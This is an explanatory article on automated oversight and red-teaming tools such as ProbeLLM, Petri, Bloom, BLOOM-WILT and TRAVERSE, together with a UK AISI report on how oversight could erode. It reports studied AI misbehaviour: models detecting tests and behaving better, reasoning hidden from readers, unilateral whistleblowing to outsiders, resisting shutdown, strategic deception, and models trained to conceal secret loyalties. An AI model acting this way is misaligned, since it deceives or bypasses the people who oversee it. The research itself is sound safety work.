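Even a very capable analyst needs something to analyse. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, concludes that today's oversight methods rely on properties that current models happen to have and future models may lack. The report draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities.

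Several properties of current models make them easier to oversee. The most important is that they write out much of their reasoning in text that people can read. They also mostly store memories and communicate with one another in text, and they have only a limited ability to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A developer could remove the readable reasoning by adopting a design in which the model reasons entirely in its internal activity, though experts disagree about whether such designs will take over. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are already getting better at telling when someone is testing them.

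Automated analysts are also vulnerable to this, since they read the same text as people do. If the written reasoning disappears, an analyst has to infer an agent's reasons from its actions, which is much harder when the actions look harmless. Methods that examine internal activity could eventually substitute for written reasoning, but Taylor and colleagues consider them too immature for now.

The report identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could deteriorate. It rates how likely and how serious they are based on its team's judgement, and only for the period before AI fully automates AI research. The report does not describe present oversight as failing. Taylor, speaking personally, calls it "pretty decent" and thinks people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad.

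Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that training does not reward models for disguising them. This resembles keeping an analyst for audits only, and has the same drawback. They also want developers to check whether each new model writes readable reasoning that matches its behaviour, and whether it acts the same in tests as in ordinary use. Few developers do this routinely. If these properties held over several generations of more capable models, the forecast of erosion would look too pessimistic. Without such measurements, an automated analyst could keep producing plausible diagnoses from reasoning that no longer reflected what the model was doing.

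## Experiments with programs that search for failures

Researchers have built several programs that search for a model's failures automatically, and published experiments give some idea of how well they work. The search is easiest when every question has a known answer, because the program can then check the model's reply against it. ProbeLLM, with which Huang and colleagues compared successive OpenAI and Mistral models, uses only such questions.

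### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of wrong answers. A second model, the generator, then uses each wrong answer as a starting point to write new questions in one of two ways. In a broad search, the program groups the questions tried so far by topic, shows the generator a typical question from each group, and asks for a question unlike them. In a local search, the generator changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name, to test whether the target also fails on variants.

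The generator can run Python code and search the web to write a question and work out its reference answer. If its code crashes, it receives the error message and can retry up to three times before the program discards the question. The target then answers the question, and GPT-5.2 judges the answer by comparing it with the reference.

The questions form a tree, with each new question attached to the one it came from. To decide where to grow the tree next, ProbeLLM gives every branch v below a question u the score

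p(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here p(v) is the share of questions generated from v that the target has failed, N(u) and N(v) are the numbers of visits to u and v, and β sets how much the program favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose u has had 12 visits and β is 0.5. A branch with 6 failures in 10 visits scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. A branch with 1 failure in 2 visits scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the program chooses it despite its lower failure rate. If the target answers the next question from that branch correctly, its score drops to about 0.80 and the program returns to the first branch. The program uses the same rule to choose between broad and local search.

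After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference. An embedding model turns each question and its error description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and a clustering algorithm looks for dense groups. Without the error descriptions, the groups would mostly reflect the topics of the questions.

Finally, a language model writes a description of each cluster, based on a few typical failures from the middle of the cluster and others from its edge. Each failure is paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly, which should keep the model from describing the weakness too broadly. For example, if a target miscounts the days between two dates only when the interval includes 29 February, its correct answers for other intervals show that "can't calculate with dates" is wrong.

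### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 target models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. The targets answered 31% to 90% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the model and benchmark. ProbeLLM looks for questions that the target is likely to get wrong, so these aren't ordinary error rates.

One experiment compared ProbeLLM with an earlier program, AutoDetect, on a single target, Llama 3.1 8B. Both programs used GPT-5.2 as the generator. AutoDetect identifies the topics on which the target has done badly, writes three harder questions about each, and repeats this for at most three rounds.

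| Source of the first questions | Wrong answers, AutoDetect | Wrong answers, ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 71% |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 46% | 90% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 78% |

ProbeLLM had more time to focus on weak spots, because each of its searches continued for 100 questions while AutoDetect started over 200 times. A high error rate is also a poor measure of what an analyst has learned, because a program could reach 100% by repeatedly rewording one question that the target can't answer.

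The number of clusters is a better measure. For four targets, Huang and colleagues also clustered the wrong answers to ordinary benchmark questions, which formed 2 to 6 clusters, compared with 10 to 19 for ProbeLLM. Having more failures doesn't fully explain the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, each set has about 240 failures, but the benchmark failures form 4 large clusters and ProbeLLM's form 19 small ones.

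Local search may account for some of this. Variants of a single question lie close together, so a clustering algorithm will tend to put them in their own cluster even if they fail for the same reason as questions in other clusters. There could therefore be fewer distinct weaknesses than clusters.

For every benchmark, the search cost less than $0.10 per question on average, including writing, answering and judging, so 500 questions cost less than $50. By comparison, *TRAIL*'s annotators earned $12.66 per trace, although a trace is much longer than a question and answer.

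### Checking ProbeLLM's failures

Five computer science students checked samples of ProbeLLM's work. They judged about 94% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts on the target's answers. Given sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated the cluster descriptions an average of 4.3 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness.

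The perfect agreement with GPT-5.2 shows only that GPT-5.2 compares answers with references reliably. If a reference is wrong, a correct answer is still counted as a failure, and these false failures make up a larger share of all failures for strong targets. Suppose 6% of the references are wrong and the target answers those questions correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80% of the questions on average, false failures would make up less than 8% of all failures. For a target that fails only 30%, they would make up a fifth. The students may also have missed some wrong references because they saw the evidence the program had collected for each answer. Some questions were also outside their field, and few computer scientists could find a mistake in a question about hyperfine splitting.

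ProbeLLM also leaves many failures unexplained. For the five targets with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fell outside every cluster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest share, with only about 150 of its 300 failures in clusters. Someone would have to read the unclustered failures to find out whether they are isolated mistakes or belong to failure modes too rare to form a dense group.

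The clusters depend somewhat on the algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues tried different settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one of them. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target. The researchers describe the clusters as robust, but at the low end of this range a pair is separated almost as often as it is kept together.

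The main experiment is also easier than the task facing a team that has to analyse a new frontier model. Its generator, GPT-5.2, was much stronger than many of the targets. Several targets are small open models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, while the paper appeared in 2026. A team analysing the best available model has no stronger model to use as the generator. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.2 as the target and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator, ProbeLLM still reported failures on 32% of questions, though some of these would be false.

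Training on the failures offers some evidence that many of them are real. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of questions the models had failed and passed. Both then did better on difficult questions from ProbeLLM and no worse on the ordinary benchmarks, which would be surprising if most of the reference answers were wrong. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 training questions.

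### Rewarding a search for rare behaviour

No reference answer exists for whether a model flatters its users or encourages a delusion, so a program that searches for such behaviour starts from a written description of it and relies on an LLM judge to recognise it. The behaviour may also be so rare that ordinary sampling almost never produces it.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour. They began with supervised examples, continued with reinforcement learning, and added a training objective that encouraged the investigators to find different ways of prompting. The investigators succeeded in bringing out hallucination, in which a model makes things up, 85% of the time.

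Reinforcement learning works less well for very rare behaviour. Suppose a target shows the behaviour in one of 10,000 replies to prompt A and one of 1,000 replies to prompt B. B is ten times better, but if an investigator samples ten replies to each prompt, there is a 99% chance that none of the replies to B will show the behaviour, and an even higher chance for A. Both prompts therefore usually earn a reward of zero. Schwettmann calls this a sparse reward, and it gives the investigator almost nothing to learn from.

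Transluce's solution, the propensity bound, uses a separate proposal model to suggest replies that do show the behaviour. The program then calculates how likely the target would have been to give them. The mathematics is simplest when a reply either shows the behaviour or does not. Let p be the target's probability of showing it after a particular prompt. If the proposal model picks each such reply y with probability Q(y), and the target would give it with probability P(y), then

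log p ≥ average over Q of [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

Suppose the proposal model chooses equally often between two replies, which the target would give with probabilities of 4 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. The true p is at least 5 in 100,000, and the bound is 4 in 100,000. If a better prompt makes both replies twice as likely, the bound doubles. The investigator therefore gets a higher reward even though neither reply has appeared in a sample.

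The bound can be far too low if the proposal model misses the target's most likely replies, so a low value doesn't show that a behaviour is rare. The calculation also requires the target's probability for a chosen reply, which outsiders can generally get only for open models. Transluce trained its agents on such models, including Llama and Qwen, according to its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

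### A catalogue of strange replies

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published collection from this line of work, with more than 175,000 transcripts that a program grouped into over 1,300 patterns. The researchers searched six open models for harmful or unexpected replies to a single user message. One of their methods gradually altered prompts using information from inside the target model, and the other generated and tested a very large number of prompts. In one pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replies in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

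The judge, Gemma 4 31B, answered a list of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour. Automated search often found gaps in these lists. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Whenever a person disagreed with the judge about a transcript, a language model revised the list, and the team repeated this until the person and the judge agreed consistently. This takes less work than labelling the whole catalogue, but people have to repeat it for every new kind of behaviour. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six targets, so any leniency towards its own replies could have affected the results.

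For each pattern, the program sampled many more replies to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. The rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. They apply only to those prompts and don't show how often real users write similar ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues have no good explanation for the Russian reply or many of the other patterns. They suggest testing which words in a prompt matter, or tracing a behaviour to the training data. So far the failures in the catalogue have been found and sorted, but a full failure analysis also has to explain them.

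### Exploring with Petri

Investigators that use the propensity bound need access to the target's probabilities, but a program that only talks to the target, such as Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), can also test closed models. A researcher using Petri describes a situation in a few sentences. In one example, a wealth management firm asks for investment advice, and the target can open a file revealing that its owners will change its instructions the next day to make it recommend risky investments to every client.

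An auditor model writes the target's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools the target calls, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 characteristics, such as deception of the user, and writes a summary with quotations so that a researcher can find the relevant passages quickly.

For Petri's release, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 situations. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, which produced 7,770 transcripts and 38,850 sets of scores. A person who spent half an hour on each transcript would need almost 4,000 hours to read them all. Petri also makes experiments faster to set up. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models depend on their written reasoning, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes.

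Petri helped Anthropic's researchers find and explain one behaviour. Some models, placed in fictional organisations, reported wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. The researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four possible influences on this behaviour, and used Petri to test them on several models.

Three of the influences had substantial effects. Models were more likely to report when they could act autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved. They were less likely to report when the activity was harmless, though they sometimes reported a company even for dumping clean water in the ocean. The fourth influence, ominous remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, so that part of the explanation did not apply to the other models.

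People had to come up with the four influences themselves. Anthropic reports that current models are poor at inventing realistic situations or research ideas from scratch, but good at producing variations on a person's idea. Petri reduces the number of transcripts people have to read, but someone still has to know what to look for.

Petri's judge also makes mistakes. Anthropic warns that it flags some harmless behaviour and misses subtle problems. Some judges called a transcript misaligned even when their instructions explicitly ruled this out, apparently because they had detected something else worth reporting. Adding categories where they could record it, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help. When the same judge scored a set of transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other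 judges did. These checks compare models with one another, and Anthropic recommends that users also review a sample of transcripts by hand.

The target may also detect that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. Auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real conversations with chatbots, and some of the simulated messages had dates from before the target's training ended. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make detection less likely, along with 70 new situations. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

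### Measuring with Bloom

Petri's scores depend heavily on the situations a researcher chooses, so they are a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Bloom, a tool Anthropic used to produce four sets of tests in a few days, is better suited to measuring this. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's four stages. A model works out what the behaviour would involve, invents situations that might bring it out, acts them out with the target, and then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

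To test whether Bloom can detect a behaviour that is present, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in ten unusual ways. They ran Bloom 50 times on each altered model and on the same model without the instructions, hiding the instructions from the models that ran and judged the conversations. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often.

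This is good evidence that Bloom's scores respond to the behaviour, but the test is fairly easy, because a model with explicit instructions may show the behaviour much more openly than one that acquired it by accident in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test for such methods. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours and not to admit it when asked. The behaviours, some of them subtle, include secret loyalty to a country.

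Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the judge and the people put the transcripts in the same order. Most of the serious disagreements involved highly technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, so a judge could do well on this test and still be unreliable for one of the behaviours.

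The results also depend on which model invents the situations. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to write questions about politics, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. Two teams that test the same target with questions from different models could therefore report different rates of political bias, even if both judges are accurate.

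### Steering the target's own replies

Bloom doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, so it can miss a behaviour that the target shows only rarely. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) addresses this by giving the model that talks to the target the scores of its earlier attempts, which it uses to revise its approach. The program also samples the target's replies differently from Bloom.

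A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BLOOM-WILT calculates two such probabilities. One, p, comes from the target as it normally runs. The other, q, comes from the same model with an added instruction to show the behaviour. The program then picks each token with a probability proportional to

p × qˢ

where s sets the strength of the steering, and s = 0 gives the target's normal replies. Suppose s is 1, one word has p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and another has p = 0.6 and q = 0.01. The weights are 0.05 and 0.006, so the program picks the first word about eight times as often, although the target normally prefers the second. It normally excludes any token with a p below 1 in 10,000, which keeps the reply close to what the target might plausibly write.

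Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours on four small open models, with 100 situations for each combination of behaviour and model. BLOOM-WILT scored higher than Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations with the same computing time. The table gives the average judge scores for two of the models as a percentage of the maximum. The lowest possible score is about 10%.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-4B, Bloom | Qwen3.5-4B, BLOOM-WILT | Gemma-4-E4B, Bloom | Gemma-4-E4B, BLOOM-WILT |
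|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking sides in politics | 84% | 99% | 75% | 80% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 30% | 93% | 17% | 19% |
| Resisting shutdown | 55% | 100% | 47% | 48% |
| Strategic deception | 68% | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| Bringing up goblins | 12% | 96% | 11% | 12% |

A stronger search can change the comparison between models. On medical advice, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30% under Bloom and Llama-3.2-3B scored 70%, which made Qwen look much safer. Under BLOOM-WILT, Qwen scored 93% and Llama scored 82%.

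Skapars and Manino included the goblins, a harmless quirk that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT, as a control. Qwen3.5-4B hardly ever mentioned goblins under Bloom, but did so in almost every conversation under BLOOM-WILT. As Skapars and Manino acknowledge, a high score therefore measures how easily a search can bring out the behaviour, which may be very different from how often users will encounter it.

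They also counted how many ordinary replies Bloom needed to reach the score of one steered reply. In six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. This suggests that the target can produce similarly bad replies without steering. The evidence is weaker for the larger numbers because Bloom kept the highest-scoring reply, and the highest of 898 scores is more likely to include a mistake by the judge than the highest of 11.

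Skapars and Manino checked their judge, a Gemma 4 model, against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.90, but they could still make the same mistakes. In another check, the judge for encouraging delusions produced false positives, giving an average score of 71% to transcripts in which the program had steered the target towards resisting shutdown. Skapars and Manino suspect that its criteria were too loose.

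A small research group can afford to run the method. On a workstation with two graphics processors, plain Bloom takes about 50 minutes to test 100 situations with eight attempts at each. Skapars and Manino gave BLOOM-WILT about the same time, enough for five attempts at each. But BLOOM-WILT needs the target's token probabilities, so it can't test a closed model through a service that returns only text.

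Besides the doubt about how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, UK AISI describes another criticism of all these searches, that even alarming behaviour may have an innocent explanation. A model that deletes important files, for example, may have misunderstood conflicting instructions. Searching for categories of question instead of individual prompts can make the findings more relevant to ordinary use. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories that are broad enough for real users to ask about but specific enough to make the target reliably break its developer's rules for its character. Such a category is also closer to a failure mode than a single strange transcript is.

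### Whether better models search better

Several of these studies used more than one model as the searcher or judge, but none isolated the effect of the model's general ability.

Huang and colleagues repeated their search on four targets with two other generators. Llama 3.3 70B is the weaker of the two.

| Target model | Wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as generator | Wrong answers, Llama 3.3 70B as generator |
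|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

The ProbeLLM paper concludes that the method "scales with stronger generators", but Llama, the weaker generator, produced a higher error rate for every target and at least as many clusters. Llama may have been better at finding weaknesses. It may also have written more questions with wrong reference answers, which would raise the error rate without revealing anything about the target. Only a separate check of each generator's questions could show how much each explanation contributed.

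Planted behaviours allow a fairer comparison, because a searcher that sees the behaviour everywhere can't separate the altered model from the original. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same situations for three such behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.1 separated the two versions best. For one behaviour, enthusiasm that grows during a conversation, GPT-5 found a difference of only one point between the versions, while the other models found about six. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so the result shows that searchers differ but not that newer ones are better. In Gupta and colleagues' experience, GPT-5 was the best at simulating complex technical settings such as coding projects.

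Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments had a correlation of 0.75 with the human labels, lower than Opus 4.1's 0.86, although Epoch rates Sonnet 4.5 as more capable. With only 40 transcripts, the difference could be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions in response to mistakes these two models made, which probably improved both correlations.

Instructions mattered a lot in Petri, too. With an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini brought out much more misaligned behaviour than the other auditors, but this advantage did not persist. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%. Anthropic could not confidently say which auditor was best. In a pilot test, Claude Sonnet 4 took two to three times as long when allowed more reasoning, and its results did not improve.

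Skapars and Manino found little difference between using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent the situations and talk to the target. With the same judge, Gemma's average score was 99.5% and Claude's was 97.7%. Scores this close to the maximum leave almost no room for a better searcher to score higher, and they may be mostly due to the steering.

There is still reason to expect better models to help. Anthropic notes that an auditor can't test a target in a setting it can't simulate, such as complex software, and newer models should be able to simulate more of these settings. To measure the improvement, researchers could have several generations of one model family search for planted behaviours like those in *AuditBench*. They would need to adjust the instructions equally carefully for each generation, or they might mistake the effect of better instructions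 for that of a better model.

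## Experiments in which models diagnose recorded failures

Search programs, benchmarks and ordinary users all produce failures faster than people can read them. An automated analyst that could sort and explain these records would save more labour than one that only finds more failures. Some automated analysts sort wrong answers to benchmark questions. Others read an agent's trace and try to identify the step where the run went wrong, which people also find hard.

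### How ErrorMap builds its categories

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a program called ErrorMap to sort about 7,000 wrong answers into 17 categories. A language model first examines each wrong answer separately, along with the question, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passage. Then it identifies the first major error and gives it a short label.

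One question asked for all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three orderings in its working but gave only one as its final answer, and the analyst labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". A developer who saw only the score of zero might have suspected an arithmetic error.

To build the categories, the analyst reads a batch of up to 500 labels and their frequencies, then proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the list as it reads more batches, checks the final version for overlaps, and assigns each label to a category. The program can repeat this process within a category to produce up to three levels. For example, "computation error" contains "formula misapplication error", which contains "spatial geometry error".

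The most common category in the resulting catalogue, ErrorAtlas, is leaving out something the question required, which accounts for 16% of the errors. The whole job took about three hours and about 7,200 calls to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need almost 120 hours.

Once the categories exist, the analyst can apply them to a new model without rebuilding them. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro this way and found that Pro made far fewer computation errors. The comparison took about 2,000 calls, so a team could easily repeat it for every release. But someone would still have to read the answers the analyst files under "Other" to find new kinds of error. The analyst also has less information about the hardest questions, because there may be no correct answers from other models to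 compare.

### Checks on the sorting

Most of the checks on ErrorMap used a second model, Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted 89% of the analyses of individual answers in ErrorAtlas. To test the categories, the checkers gave it an error and two categories, the assigned one and another picked at random, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because a wrong category can still fit better than a random one. For example, if the analyst files a case of incomplete reasoning under "logical reasoning error", that category will still look better than "unit conversion error".

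Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalysed the same answers with reworded instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25% of the pairs, the two labels named different errors. The rest differed only in how specific they were or in how much of the error they covered. One mistake can often be described in several ways, so both labels may be defensible. But a developer whose diagnosis changes with the wording of the instructions cannot easily tell which version to act on.

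The categories were more stable than the labels. A run with reworded instructions and a larger sample recovered 88% of the original categories. A smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52%, including most of the common ones.

The closest thing to a human check on ErrorMap's totals came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning whose creators had classified GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation, and ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. This suggests that ErrorMap can identify a model's main weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the individual diagnoses were right, because mistakes can cancel out. For example, the totals would not change if ten reasoning errors were labeled as calculation errors and ten calculation errors as reasoning errors.

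*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a related tool that can work without reference answers. An LLM judge gives every response a score and a written critique. The program then groups the critiques into recurring issues, counts them, and links each issue to its responses so that a user can read the examples. When a language model does the grouping, the tool makes about two calls per response.

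CLEAR's judge, GPT-4o, flagged 48% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers to technical questions and 23% of Phi-4's. The judge caught more unsupported claims when it was given criteria written for the task, but with general instructions it found problems that nobody had listed, such as answers that broke off abruptly. A team that used only one set of instructions would probably miss some failure modes.

Twelve AI practitioners and researchers, most of whom normally inspect outputs by hand, tried CLEAR. They gave it an average of 4.25 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness on a Likert scale, which usually runs from 1 to 5. Some found its descriptions of issues vague. These ratings show that people found the tool useful, but users can't easily tell whether a list of issues is accurate without reading the responses themselves.

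### Poor results on agent traces in 2025

Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models on TRAIL in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. On the GAIA research tasks, its location accuracy was 54.6%, but its joint accuracy, which requires both the location and the type of error to be right, was only 18.3%. Its joint accuracy on software tasks was 5%. The software traces were too long for three of the models to process, including OpenAI's o3.

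Who&When requires the judge model to identify only the agent responsible for a failure and the step with the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues' best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. They tried giving the judge the whole log at once, showing it the log one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. Giving it the whole log worked best for finding the agent, and going step by step usually worked best for finding the step.

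On the shorter runs, GPT-4o chose the right step about 13% of the time when given the whole log, compared with 19% for random guessing. On the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

Stronger models did not reliably improve accuracy. On the runs by Magentic-One, the hand-built team of agents, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the accuracy of the step-by-step method from 7.9% to 13.8%, but replacing it with DeepSeek R1 lowered it to 6.9%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning improved every measure.

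Although the judges often blamed the wrong agent in a particular run, all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures overall. That might be enough for a team deciding which agent to improve first, but not for someone trying to explain a rare and serious failure, who can't rely on errors cancelling out across runs.

### Six judges look for the first mistake

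*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger test. Its benchmark, TRAVERSE, has 1,423 traces: 600 from software repair, 721 from tasks in a computer terminal and 102 from bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each trace, if there was one. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

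Six frontier models served as judges. Each read a whole trace and returned the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. The table shows the results for software repair, where 306 runs contained a mistake and 294 did not. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Exact step | Within three steps | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
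|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 74% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 32% | 17% |

On terminal tasks, the best judge, GPT-5.5, found the exact step in 32.3% of faulty runs and came within three steps in 53.5%. This is better than guessing. The median faulty run had 23 steps, so a step chosen at random would be right about 4% of the time in a run of that length.

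GPT-5.5's answer was within three steps of the mistake in only about half of the faulty software runs. An answer that close could save a reader a lot of time, because it narrows the search to seven steps, but the reader doesn't know in advance which answers are that close. If the mistake isn't in those seven steps, the reader has to go through the rest of the trace.

A judge that wrongly calls a run clean also fails to locate its mistake, so the low scores for exact location include both missed failures and wrongly located ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the faulty software runs. Among those it flagged, it found the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%. Its much lower score in the table is therefore mostly due to missed failures, and better instructions about when to flag a run might help.

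Two annotators independently located each first mistake, agreeing on the step with a kappa of 0.73, and a third person settled disagreements. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from the human labels, but the annotators agreed with each other far more often than the judges agreed with them.

The judges did much better on bioinformatics, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of faulty runs. The bioinformatics runs were short, with a median of fewer than ten steps, and only 38 were faulty. The annotators also saw suggestions from a language model while labelling. They had instructions to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may still have biased some labels towards the answers that models tend to give.

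### Flagging too much or too little

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a faulty run is much easier than locating its first mistake. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that really are faulty) and recall R (the share of faulty runs that the judge flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best F1 scores were 69.9% for software tasks and 88.2% for terminal tasks. Faulty runs made up 51% of the software traces and 75% of the terminal traces, so a program that flagged every run as faulty would score 67.5% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 was the only judge to beat this baseline on software tasks, by just over two points. Four judges beat it on terminal tasks, none by more than three points.

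F1 alone is a poor guide to whether a judge can tell faulty runs from clean ones, because a judge that flags every run can still score well. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest F1 on software, but it was roughly twice as likely to flag a faulty run as a clean one. GPT-5.5 was only about one and a half times as likely.

Every judge either raised many false alarms or missed many failures, and which it did depended on the task as well as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the faulty software runs, yet on terminal tasks it flagged 92% of the faulty runs and about half of the clean ones. A team therefore can't assume that a correction for a judge's bias on one kind of task will work on another.

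A judge that finds the first mistake in a run would also leave many failures unexplained. In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues collected, nobody could identify a single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually.

### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, to label every step of a trace as correct or incorrect. Its training set of 1,904 software and terminal traces had a label for each step but no explanations, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels and had it write the explanations. They kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched the labels exactly, and trained Scout to imitate them.

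In a further stage of reinforcement learning, Scout wrote its own analyses and received a reward for accurate ones. Most steps in a trace are correct, which makes the reward hard to design. Let C be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and I the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a faulty run, the reward is

r = 0.7 × C × I + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if Scout recognises that the run is faulty and 0 if it does not. Suppose 5 of a run's 30 steps are wrong. If Scout calls every step correct, C is 1 and I is 0. The average of C and I would be 0.5, a generous score for finding nothing, but their product is 0. If Scout catches three of the wrong steps and wrongly flags five correct ones, C is 0.8, I is 0.6 and the product is 0.48.

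Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the frontier judges, including in bioinformatics, a field it was not trained on. Their tables of location accuracy cover only the six frontier judges, so the most detailed evidence for Scout comes from another test, in which an agent attempted each task several times and a judge chose which attempt to keep.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
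|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Best attempt according to Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Best attempt according to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Best attempt according to Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro there amounts to about five tasks. On SWE-bench, its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash is three tasks out of 500. Rahman and colleagues say they removed overlap with the training data for their test of location accuracy, but they don't say they did so for this test. If Scout trained on traces from some of the same terminal tasks, it may have had an advantage.

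Choosing a successful attempt also requires less than diagnosing a failed one, because Scout could choose well by detecting that a run had gone wrong, without locating the error.

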